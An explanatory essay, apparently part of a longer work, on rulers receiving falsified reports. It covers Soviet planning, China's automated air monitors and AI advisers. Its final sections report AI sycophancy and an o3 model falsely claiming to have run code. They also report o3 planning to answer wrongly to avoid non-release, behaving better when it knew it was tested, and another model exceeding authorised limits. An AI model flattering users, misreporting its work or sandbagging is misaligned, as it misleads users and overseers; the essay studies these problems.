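People still had to supply the original figures. In the introduction to his book on OGAS, the media historian Benjamin Peters describes a system that would manage the economy's information in collaboration with workers, managers and planners. A factory director who falsified a paper form could enter the same false number at a terminal.

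A network might still have made plan fraud harder by comparing one enterprise's reports with another's. If one data bank had held the accounts of both suppliers and customers, a computer could quickly have found every steel mill whose customers had not signed for all the steel it claimed to have delivered. If a customer had signed for steel it never received, the two reports would have agreed, and planners would have had to ask why the customer had made so little from its steel. The customer would then have needed an excuse or an accomplice of its own. Larger conspiracies are harder to organise, although the Ryazan and Uzbek frauds show that officials could manage them.

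### Why the government never built OGAS

Glushkov's draft reached the government in 1964. Vladimir Starovsky, head of the Central Statistical Administration, objected that the system was too complicated and expensive. The plan then spent years in his agency and in Gosplan. On 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented it to the Politburo, a year after the United States launched ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay by Peters published by CIRSD, opens with this meeting.

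Neither Brezhnev, the party leader, nor Kosygin, the premier, attended the Politburo meeting on the network, according to Yee's (2017) review of Peters's book, *How Not to Network a Nation*. The statistical administration was to run the network, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his own ministry. The Politburo refused to fund the full project but did not quite reject the idea. In 1971 a party congress endorsed more computer systems for individual organisations, without the national network that was supposed to join them. Glushkov kept trying, sending the leadership a note about computing every two months on average from 1968 to 1980.

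Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, attributes the failure to infighting and unregulated competition among Soviet institutions. He rejects technical backwardness as an explanation because the Soviet military had working networks. The historian Loren Graham's review in Technology and Society quotes the book on "entrenched bureaucratic corruption and conflicts of interest". Peters says the agencies of a supposedly planned state behaved like rival firms, while the American state and universities cooperated to build ARPANET.

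The historian Slava Gerovitch (2008) puts more weight on the relationship between information and power. In *InterNyet*, he followed the proposals as agencies circulated, debated and revised them, and concluded that the computer scientists hoped to reform the government "with a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". The systems that officials did accept fit this description. Glushkov's institute installed one at a television factory in Lviv in 1967, and nine defence ministries adopted a common model for their enterprises. These systems helped each organisation run itself and left it in control of its own data.

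The two explanations are compatible. Peters explains why the agencies blocked one another. If Gerovitch is right, even a completed network might have changed little, because the same agencies would have decided what went into it and who could see it.

Cost probably mattered more than Peters allows. A count in January 1970 found about 5,500 working computers in the whole Soviet Union, compared with 62,500 in the United States, and OGAS needed equipment at 20,000 enterprises and organisations. Some could have used terminals connected to a larger computer elsewhere. A few military networks show that Soviet engineers could link computers, but equipping the entire economy was a much bigger job. Glushkov expected savings of five times the investment over the first fifteen years, but the finance ministry had to find the money before any savings came in.

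It is harder to tell how much officials feared exposure. Kitov and Kitova mention a reluctance to work under strict computer control, and any director who had committed plan fraud had good reason to keep his records from Moscow. But directors did not decide OGAS's fate. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* names the ministries, the statistical administration and Gosplan as the main opponents, and says that the last two feared losing influence. The known objections were about money and control, so rivalry seems the best explanation for the 1970 decision, with the cost making it easier to refuse. Fear of being caught lying may have strengthened the resistance lower down, but there is little direct evidence for it. A ministry that computerised its own accounts and refused to share them could have been protecting its power or hiding false figures.

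Most managers also had no pressing reason to want the better calculations of cost or quality that the system offered, because they earned their bonuses for gross output.

### China automates its air monitors

China's experiment was much narrower. From 2005 the central government judged city leaders partly on environmental results, but the cities' own environmental bureaus collected and submitted the pollution data without outside checks. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly data from its own monitor. Its readings were typically higher than the official figures, and many residents stopped trusting the government's numbers.

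The government responded with a national network of automatic monitoring. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) studied what happened to reported levels of PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across. Cities already measured PM10 with instruments and kept the same equipment and method, but the readings now went to the central government in real time, before local officials could edit them. If one station's readings did not match those of its neighbours, the system alerted the central government.

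Officials could previously lower the reported average by leaving out polluted hours and days, because the old rules required only 60 days of readings to calculate an annual figure. A city with 60 clean days at 50 micrograms per cubic metre and 305 dirty days at 110 would have a true average of 100, but it could report 50 without inventing any readings by counting only the clean days. The new rules raised the minimum to 324 days.

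The central government introduced the system in three waves. The last column of the table gives Greenstone and colleagues' estimates of the sudden rise in reported PM10, in micrograms per cubic metre, for the cities with usable data.

| Deadline | Cities | Stations | Rise in reported PM10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2013 | 74 | 496 | 28 |
| 1 January 2014 | 116 | 449 | 65 |
| November 2014 | 177 | 552 | no earlier data |

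Their sample covers 654 stations in 123 cities from the first two waves. In simplified form, their equation is

reported PM10 = *β* × automated + trend + controls.

*Automated* is 0 before a city's switchover and 1 afterwards. The model allows the trend to differ before and after that date, and it controls for weather, time of year and lasting differences between stations. Real pollution changes from day to day, but there is no reason for it to jump in each city on the day that city connects its monitors. A sudden jump, measured by *β*, therefore suggests that the figures before the switch were false.

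The jump averaged 35 micrograms, or 35 percent of the average level after automation. Cities could switch before their deadline, and some might have chosen a time of year when cleaner air would hide the change. In the 84 cities that switched on the deadline itself, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. Those deadlines fell in midwinter, when Chinese air is dirtiest, so Greenstone and colleagues also compared stations in the first wave with their nearest neighbours in the second, which were not yet automated. Over the following year, reported PM10 was 24 to 32 percent higher at the automated stations.

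Satellite measurements of how much sunlight airborne particles block provided an independent check. They showed no jump when the monitors went online, and neither did readings from American consulates. Dialogue Earth's *Seeing China's pollution from space* gives an uncertainty of about 25 percent for one satellite-based model and notes that satellites cannot distinguish particles near the ground from those high above it. These limitations matter less here because an error that is the same before and after the switchover cannot hide a sudden change.

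### What the jump implied about earlier figures

Greenstone and colleagues used the satellite and weather data to estimate what the old PM10 figures should have been. Their corrected average is 29 percent higher than the reported one. Breathing an extra 35 micrograms per cubic meter over a lifetime would shorten an average resident's life by more than two years.

Falsification varied greatly between cities. Among the 74 cities studied individually, the rise was statistically clear in 33, and in 12 it was more than 75 micrograms. Officials in poorer and more polluted cities tended to hide more. Adding the same percentage to every city's old data would therefore not correct it, just as a uniform discount would not have corrected the 1958 harvest reports.

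Officials falsified mainly PM10, the pollutant that affected their evaluations, which determined the government's overall index more than 90 percent of the time. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change, a pattern that careless measurement is unlikely to have produced.

The old figures also hid the trend. Satellite data showed the air gradually improving during these years, while reported PM10 rose in 2012 and 2013 as cities began sending honest data. A minister who relied on the official series would have concluded that the campaign against pollution was failing when it was starting to work.

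Residents had been misled too. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 percent. Publicity about the new system probably caused some of this increase, but the increase still suggests that many people would have protected themselves earlier if they had known how bad the air was.

### Water cannon, gauze and contracts

Once officials could no longer edit the readings, some changed the air that reached the instruments. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials spraying water near the stations to wash particles out of the air. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, took it out when the readings fell suspiciously low, and put it back when pollution rose. Local officials could follow their city's ranking on a mobile app, so they knew when they needed better readings.

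Courts treated this as a computer crime. In 2017 a court in Xi'an sentenced several people, including local environmental officials, to up to 22 months in prison for damaging a computer information system. The next year a court in Shanxi province convicted 16 people of interfering about a hundred times with the six national stations in the city of Linfen. It sentenced the former head of the city's environmental bureau to two years.

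The central government had taken control of the stations from the cities before the Linfen tampering. In late 2015 it divided the stations into 12 groups and hired six private companies to run two groups each from 2016. The environment ministry paid the companies, and each ran stations in cities scattered across several provinces, which was supposed to prevent close ties with local leaders.

City governments could still buy other things from the same companies, such as extra monitors for industrial zones. Fisman and colleagues examined 431 such contracts, using city-company pairs that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018. If a company ran a city's stations, the reform raised the company's chance of signing a contract with that city in a given quarter by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger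 at the time of the 2018 National People's Congress, and so young enough for promotion.

After a city signed such a contract, the pollution recorded at its stations fell by 3 to 5 percent, while satellite estimates showed no clear change. Local regulators also penalised fewer factories for air pollution within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with factories further away. Fisman and colleagues infer that companies provided better readings in return for the contracts, which made cleaning the air less urgent.

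This evidence is less direct than that for the earlier falsification. Fisman and colleagues did not catch any company altering a reading, and satellite measurements are a much better check on a 35 percent jump than on a 4 percent fall. The timing and the age pattern still make an innocent explanation unlikely. The researchers also estimate that the contracts offset between 65 and 130 percent of the real improvement in air quality, but that estimate covers only cities that began with high pollution and uses a benchmark from another study of real-time monitoring.

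Even if that finding is right, the distortion it shows in reported pollution was far smaller than before automation. To lower the readings, officials now had to block a sampler and risk prison, or win over a company the ministry had chosen, whereas before they could simply write down a lower number.

### Weighing the right thing

Automation worked well for PM10 because the particles have a fixed definition, an instrument can measure them without human judgement, and satellites, neighbouring stations and foreign consulates provided separate measurements. When nobody can make a second measurement, a ruler has to trust whoever controls the instrument.

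An accurate instrument can also record a misleading quantity. An automatic scale would have correctly weighed the rice that officials in Huanjiang presented repeatedly and the meat that Ryazan bought in other regions. To discover either fraud, an inspector needed to know where the rice or meat had come from.

Instruments do not explain what they record. A pollution sensor can register a lower reading, but not whether a factory installed a filter, the wind changed or an official sprayed the station with water. Perfectly accurate scales would have confirmed Xinyang's grain deliveries in 1959 without showing that they included the peasants' food.

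Leaders also can't decide what a plan should demand from measurements alone. With accurate sensors at every cotton gin, Moscow could have learned how much cotton Uzbekistan really produced, but its leaders would still have had to decide whether that much cotton was worth draining the Aral Sea. They would also have needed someone willing to tell them that it was not.

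## Whether an AI adviser would give a ruler more candid reports

Unlike a pollution sensor, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can answer when a ruler asks whether his policy is sensible. He could ask it whether the figures in a harvest report are plausible, or whether a cotton target is worth the water needed to meet it. The system has no post to lose and no family for the secret police to arrest. If he has learned that frightened people tell him what he hopes to hear, he may decide that it is the one adviser he can trust.

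The more a ruler relies on an AI adviser, the more power he gives to whoever shapes its answers, perhaps the company that built it or the aide who types in the questions. The system itself could also steer him if its training has left it with aims that differ from his.

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview from before the 2024 American election, the historian Yuval Noah Harari advised rulers such as Vladimir Putin and Nicolás Maduro not to rush to embrace AI. He pointed out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while generals, governors and relatives overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An autocrat who relies on AI takes on a far more capable subordinate. In a Spotmedia interview, *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari added that an AI able to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court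 and state governors, whereas in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one paranoid person.

Harari thinks an AI could very easily manipulate a dictator. There is some evidence that AI can persuade ordinary people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But a dictator's suspicion might protect him. Courtiers have manipulated paranoid rulers, as Harari says, but Stalin also had statisticians shot after they produced an accurate census, and a ruler like that could easily distrust a machine.

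### What the ruler knows and whom he believes

The argument assumes that the ruler knows his officials mislead him, and many rulers apparently do. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, notes that authoritarian governments quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read, and set up petition systems. They would probably not do this if they trusted what their officials told them. However, an essay in The New York Times (2026) argues that autocrats surrounded by loyalists can start to believe the praise and cut themselves off from expert advice. A ruler who believes the praise has no reason to seek more candid reports from an AI.

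Mao knew in 1959 that some reports were false, but he thought peasants were hiding grain. He might have asked an AI adviser where they were hiding it, and a system that answered without questioning his assumption would have directed him to search barns.

It is also uncertain how much weight he would give the answer. Psychologists measure how far advice moves someone with the weight of advice:

weight = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

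*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) compared advice from an AI with advice from people by measuring how far participants moved from their first answer toward the adviser's. If a minister first puts the harvest at 300 million tonnes, an adviser says 200 million and she settles on 250 million, the weight of the advice is 0.5. Participants changed their answers at different rates depending on the source, but AI advice had more influence in only some of the tasks. The results depended largely on which source participants expected to be better at the task. A ruler who thinks his county secretaries are liars would probably expect more of the machine, though few participants in such experiments are in his position.

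A ruler might also like an AI adviser for reasons unrelated to candour. In a half-mocking column for the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru in October 2026, Valentin Bogdanov wrote that Donald Trump had found an adviser that doesn't argue, scheme, threaten to resign or leak secrets to newspapers. But an adviser that never argues is a poor source of bad news. Li Rui's willingness to argue made him useful to Mao over the Three Gorges dam.

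### Heads of government who consult chatbots

Several heads of government have used AI systems since 2025, mostly for modest purposes. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion, such as on what others had done. In PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'*, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, warned that relying on such systems for simple things breeds overconfidence. Kristersson's spokesman answered that no sensitive information ended up in the chatbots, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. That precaution was sensible, but it also meant the chatbots could not check confidential reports.

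Politis' *Με prosecco και ChatGPT επεξεργαζόταν την ομιλία του Βρετανού πρωθυπουργού* reports that in November 2026 an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked ChatGPT for comments on a draft speech. Life.ru reported that when Putin was asked in October whether he used chatbots, he joked that he used the Presidential Administration, which used everything humanity had thought up. If AI advice reaches him that way, it passes through the same officials whose candour is in doubt.

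The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, has given AI the most formal role. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would join the Cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. By September 2026 the Cabinet had a system of 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation, assess their effects and make recommendations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. These government announcements describe what the system is for, but not whether an AI adviser has ever contradicted a minister or what happened if one did.

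*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Time magazine's account of a December 2025 meeting in which Trump spent hours asking Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. An official who was present said Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

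The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* points out that the outcome has been messier than the prediction suggested, since Venezuelans still haven't had free elections. Two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, demanded that the White House preserve its exchanges with chatbots. They feared that the chatbots could make mistakes or that outsiders, including the developers, could manipulate them, according to InternetUA, citing Politico.

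The idea that a misinformed ruler would value AI above his officials is still a prediction, since no ruler is known to have put an AI system's answer above his officials' reports. Even in Trump's case, nobody has shown that Grok contradicted his intelligence agencies or changed his mind. Leaders may well be relying on AI more than they admit. When reporters asked Trump how he used AI, he said he didn't want to tell them (The Korea Times, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, 2026).

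### Censored data and false reports

An AI adviser can draw only on its training data and on what people give it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that this makes AI dangerous for autocrats to rely on. Machine learning systems improve by making guesses and adjusting when the guesses turn out wrong. Governments learn in a similar way. In a democracy, voters, newspapers and opposition parties complain when a policy fails, and people harmed by a biased algorithm can protest. An autocrat has silenced most of these critics. If he trains his systems on the data that remain, their answers will reflect his own views, but he may take them as independent confirmation and become more confident in a bad policy.

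An AI system trained on arrest records to find dissidents will direct the police towards groups they already arrest, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. More data can't correct this if it comes from the same police.

Farrell and colleagues also describe a failure to report disease in the Chinese city of Wuhan. China had built an internet-based system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities punished the doctor who first reported it. They also didn't use the reporting system, so better software in Beijing would have had no reports to analyse.

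Farrell was partly rebutting Harari, who argued in 2018 that the concentration of information, the great weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, could become their decisive advantage with AI. Farrell later conceded that the essay's bold claims were plausible but not proven. Harari has also become more cautious. In the interview before the 2024 election, he presented the advantage as only one hypothesis and warned that a "Leninist AI" would eventually make terrible mistakes with no mechanism to correct them.

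The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of the argument. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them for political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company uses. He then examined how well AI trained on such material could do a censor's work. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. Adding more of the same data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which was outside the censors' reach, improved accuracy significantly. This version of the paper dates from 2025, and its conclusions match those of the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

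Collecting more data does little to replace the complaints that fear suppresses. Suppose that in a free country one post in 100 complains about grain collection, so 10 million posts give a system 100,000 complaints to learn from. If fear reduces the rate to one in 100,000, the same number of posts contains only 100. Collecting ten times as many posts raises the total to 1,000, and these come from unusually reckless people or use code words. Foreign posts can fill only part of the gap because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, coded speech on Chinese platforms may not resemble political talk on Twitter.

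Yang tested software that recognises forbidden speech, which is a different task from advising a ruler. His result applies most directly to questions about public opinion, because an AI trained only on what frightened people publish will estimate poorly whether peasants support a policy. The result applies less directly to harvest figures, where the danger is that someone has entered a false number.

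Censorship can also affect chatbots built abroad. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) reports that Baidu Baike, a government-backed Chinese encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is banned in China, has 1.3 million. Systems that learn Chinese from the internet are therefore trained on far more of the official version. When asked why Mao was a great leader, ChatGPT praised him more in Chinese than in English. Autocracies, in turn, use data from democracies to improve their censorship, according to *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023).

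An AI's sources can be slanted even without state censorship. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that many news organisations that scrutinise politicians now block AI companies' web crawlers, while some campaign websites do not. In an autocracy, the state's newspapers would presumably be the easiest source to collect. Developers have also made their systems so careful to avoid accusations of bias that they often repeat political claims without evaluating them.

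### Advice that suits the user

An AI adviser with accurate data might still not give a ruler a candid answer. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that match their own views. This encourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models the effect mathematically. In the model, an AI has better information than its user about something that affects his welfare, and its objective combines accuracy with how well off he believes he is. It therefore shifts its advice towards what he would like to believe. A naive user mistakes this shift for information. A sophisticated user can correct for the predictable part, but he still learns less than he would from an honest system because the advice changes less when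 the facts change.

Say a ruler hopes for a harvest of 375 million tonnes. An honest system reports the real harvest, give or take 10 million tonnes. An accommodating system reports a figure four-fifths of the way from the truth to his hopes:

report = 0.2 × real harvest + 0.8 × 375, give or take 10

| Million tonnes | Honest system | Accommodating system |
|---|---|---|
| Report if the harvest is 200 | 190–210 | 330–350 |
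| Report if the harvest is 250 | 240–260 | 340–360 |
| An example report | 225 | 345 |
| Harvests that could lie behind it | 215–235 | 175–275 |

A naive ruler reads 345 million and believes it. A sophisticated one who knows the formula works out that the real harvest is between 175 and 275 million tonnes, which could mean a serious shortage or plenty. Unlike the supervisor in Prendergast's theory of yes-men, this ruler knows exactly how his adviser shades the report, but he still can't recover the figure. (The formula is invented and much simpler than Egorov and Sonin's model.)

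They also find that better-informed users receive more informative and less slanted advice, so the system is least useful to a poorly informed ruler. Flattery does the most damage when a user's wishes differ from his beliefs. It would therefore be especially harmful to a ruler who hopes the harvest is good but has begun to doubt it, and who is likely to want a second opinion.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, some discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more, so a ruler could mistake sycophancy for good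 advice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. It randomly assigned people in 30 decision tasks to have no chat, an ordinary AI chat, or a chat with an AI instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary AI favoured whatever people were already inclined to do, but on average it still made their choices less polarised. This effect was significant at the 10 percent level in ten tasks, while only one task showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance would produce about three significant results in 30, split between the two directions, so the pattern is unlikely to be luck. A sympathetic answer can apparently still contain facts that change a person's mind. However, this result comes from an ordinary chatbot, and a ruler could have one tuned specially for him.

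A ruler can also get the answer he wants by framing the question to favour it. In the autumn of 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's chatbot, Gemini, that supported his position on whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend Cabinet meetings. An opposition legislator, Na Kyung-won, accused him of framing the question to get a favourable reply. According to The Korea Times, she said Gemini's output had also included a warning that one justification for their attendance could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. Lee's office said he had used Gemini only to verify legal facts. In a democracy, an opponent could check the question and object publicly, which few of Mao's colleagues would have dared to do after Lushan.

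### Operators with careers to protect

The people who build and run a ruler's AI have posts and families to lose. They choose its training data, reward it for certain kinds of answers, write its standing instructions and decide which reports it may read. If an honest answer enrages the ruler, an engineer can change the system before the ruler asks again. Operators who are afraid can therefore make the AI's reports as false as a frightened official's, even though the AI itself feels no fear.

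Governments already act against chatbots whose answers offend them. UNN reported in July 2025 that Turkey had blocked Grok for "insulting" President Erdoğan and his mother. China banned ChatGPT because it feared a gap in its internet controls, according to Yang. Developers who want to sell to such governments learn which answers to avoid. If a ruler keeps the versions that please him and replaces the others, he will eventually have a system that flatters him, even if nobody designed it to.

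A government's chatbot can contradict its leader. In late September 2026, Trump unveiled America.gov, an official website with an AI chatbot. When The Daily Beast asked the chatbot whether he had won the 2020 election, as he has long claimed, it answered that Joe Biden had won. But American contractors have far less to fear than Stalin's statisticians did, and the certified result was public.

Having an owner outside the local hierarchy helps only while that owner wants nothing from the people being inspected. Like the private companies that ran China's air monitors, an AI company could be tempted to please the ministries it was supposed to check if they were also its customers.

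Officials would adapt to the AI as well. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a human adviser who can predict what an AI will recommend to his client and shifts his own advice to counteract it. Suppose an official wants the ruler to believe in a harvest of 300 million tonnes and expects him to give 40 percent of the weight to an AI that estimates 200 million. The official must then report about 367 million, because 0.6 × 367 + 0.4 × 200 is roughly 300. If the ruler doesn't consult the AI that day, he may believe 367 million. An AI whose estimates officials can predict could therefore make their own reports less accurate.

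### What an AI could check

An AI could have exposed many of the frauds in China and the Soviet Union. Current models are trained on enough information about farming to reject a reported rice yield of 978 tonnes per hectare. They could also compare reported harvests with the grain that left the villages, as Tauger did some sixty years later for the 1932 harvest, and repeat this for every county each month.

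Railway records, flour mills' accounts and satellite images of crops come from different people with different interests. A county secretary who falsified his report would also need help from railway clerks and millers to avoid being caught when it was compared with these sources.

Any such system needs a threshold for how suspicious a report must look before it raises an alarm. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes this problem in systems that search for political threats, where lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also flags more innocent people. False reports pose the same tradeoff. Suppose 400 of 2,000 counties falsify their harvest figures. A low threshold might catch 360 of them and wrongly flag 160 honest counties. A higher one might flag only 16 honest counties but miss 200 of the false reports. If the ruler treats an alarm as proof of guilt, he will punish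 160 honest secretaries under the low threshold, and the others will learn to report figures that don't raise an alarm.

An AI is much easier to test than an official. The ruler's staff could give it old county reports for which investigators later established the real harvest, and count how many false ones it identified, provided the answers were not in its training data. They could also put the same question to fresh copies of the system, posing once as an enthusiast for the policy and once as a sceptic. A county secretary would notice such a test. Egorov and Sonin show that varying a user's stated wishes and beliefs separately can reveal how much the AI's answers depend on the facts, even when testers cannot change the facts. For example, an AI that reports a larger harvest when only the user's stated hopes have risen is flattering him.

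Asking several AI systems is less useful if they were trained on the same text. Three chatbots trained on the same state newspapers may be no more independent of one another than the dignitaries in Ryazan who jointly denied the meat fraud.

Even an imperfect AI adviser could improve on the reports these rulers received. A somewhat flattering system with access to railway and milling records could have produced a harvest figure much closer to the truth than the minimum that China's vice-premier guaranteed in 1958.

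### Correct answers and honest ones

A good score on such tests shows that a system can find the truth when there is a known answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the system will be honest when there isn't one. An honest system would pass, but so would one that its operators had tuned to mislead the ruler on a few subjects that mattered to them. They would want it to be accurate about everything else so that he would be more likely to believe the occasional lie. If he thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the system is honest, and honest and dishonest systems are equally likely to pass his test, he should still think the chance is 70 percent after it passes.

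An AI adviser's accuracy can mislead a ruler even if nobody intends it to. Training may reward correct answers where raters can check them and agreeable answers where they can't, so a system could be reliable on arithmetic and sycophantic about the ruler's achievements. Trump could soon see whether Venezuelans celebrated Maduro's capture, but Grok's accuracy on that point revealed little about whether it had been candid about Trump's legacy, which nobody could check within a month.

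AI systems have also given false accounts of their own work. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research group Transluce described an early version of an OpenAI model that claimed to have run code it had no means of running. It once said it had run code on a laptop outside the chat, and it defended such claims when users questioned them. This resembles a Soviet manager reporting goods that his factory had not made. A ruler who asks an AI to check 2,000 county reports needs a way to confirm that it has checked them all.

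An AI system can also act as if it had a career to protect. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of OpenAI models for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. In one test, the finished o3 model read in company documents that a model scoring above 50 percent in chemistry would not be released. Its written reasoning then included a plan to answer some questions wrongly. Further training reduced covert actions from 13 percent of test runs to 0.4 percent. But the model behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested, so it may be less honest in real use than the 0.4 percent figure suggests. The test situations were artificial, and o3 is no longer a leading model.

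Developers still struggle to control their newest systems. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Someone relying on such a system would need an independent record of its actions, although exceeding instructions is not direct evidence that a system would lie about its work.

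A ruler can improve his chances of getting candid reports by secretly checking some of the AI's answers, if the system cannot recognise which questions are tests. If it distorts one answer in 20 at random and his inspectors check 60 answers, the chance that they find no distortion is less than 5 percent. But he would need inspectors who dared to tell him what they found.
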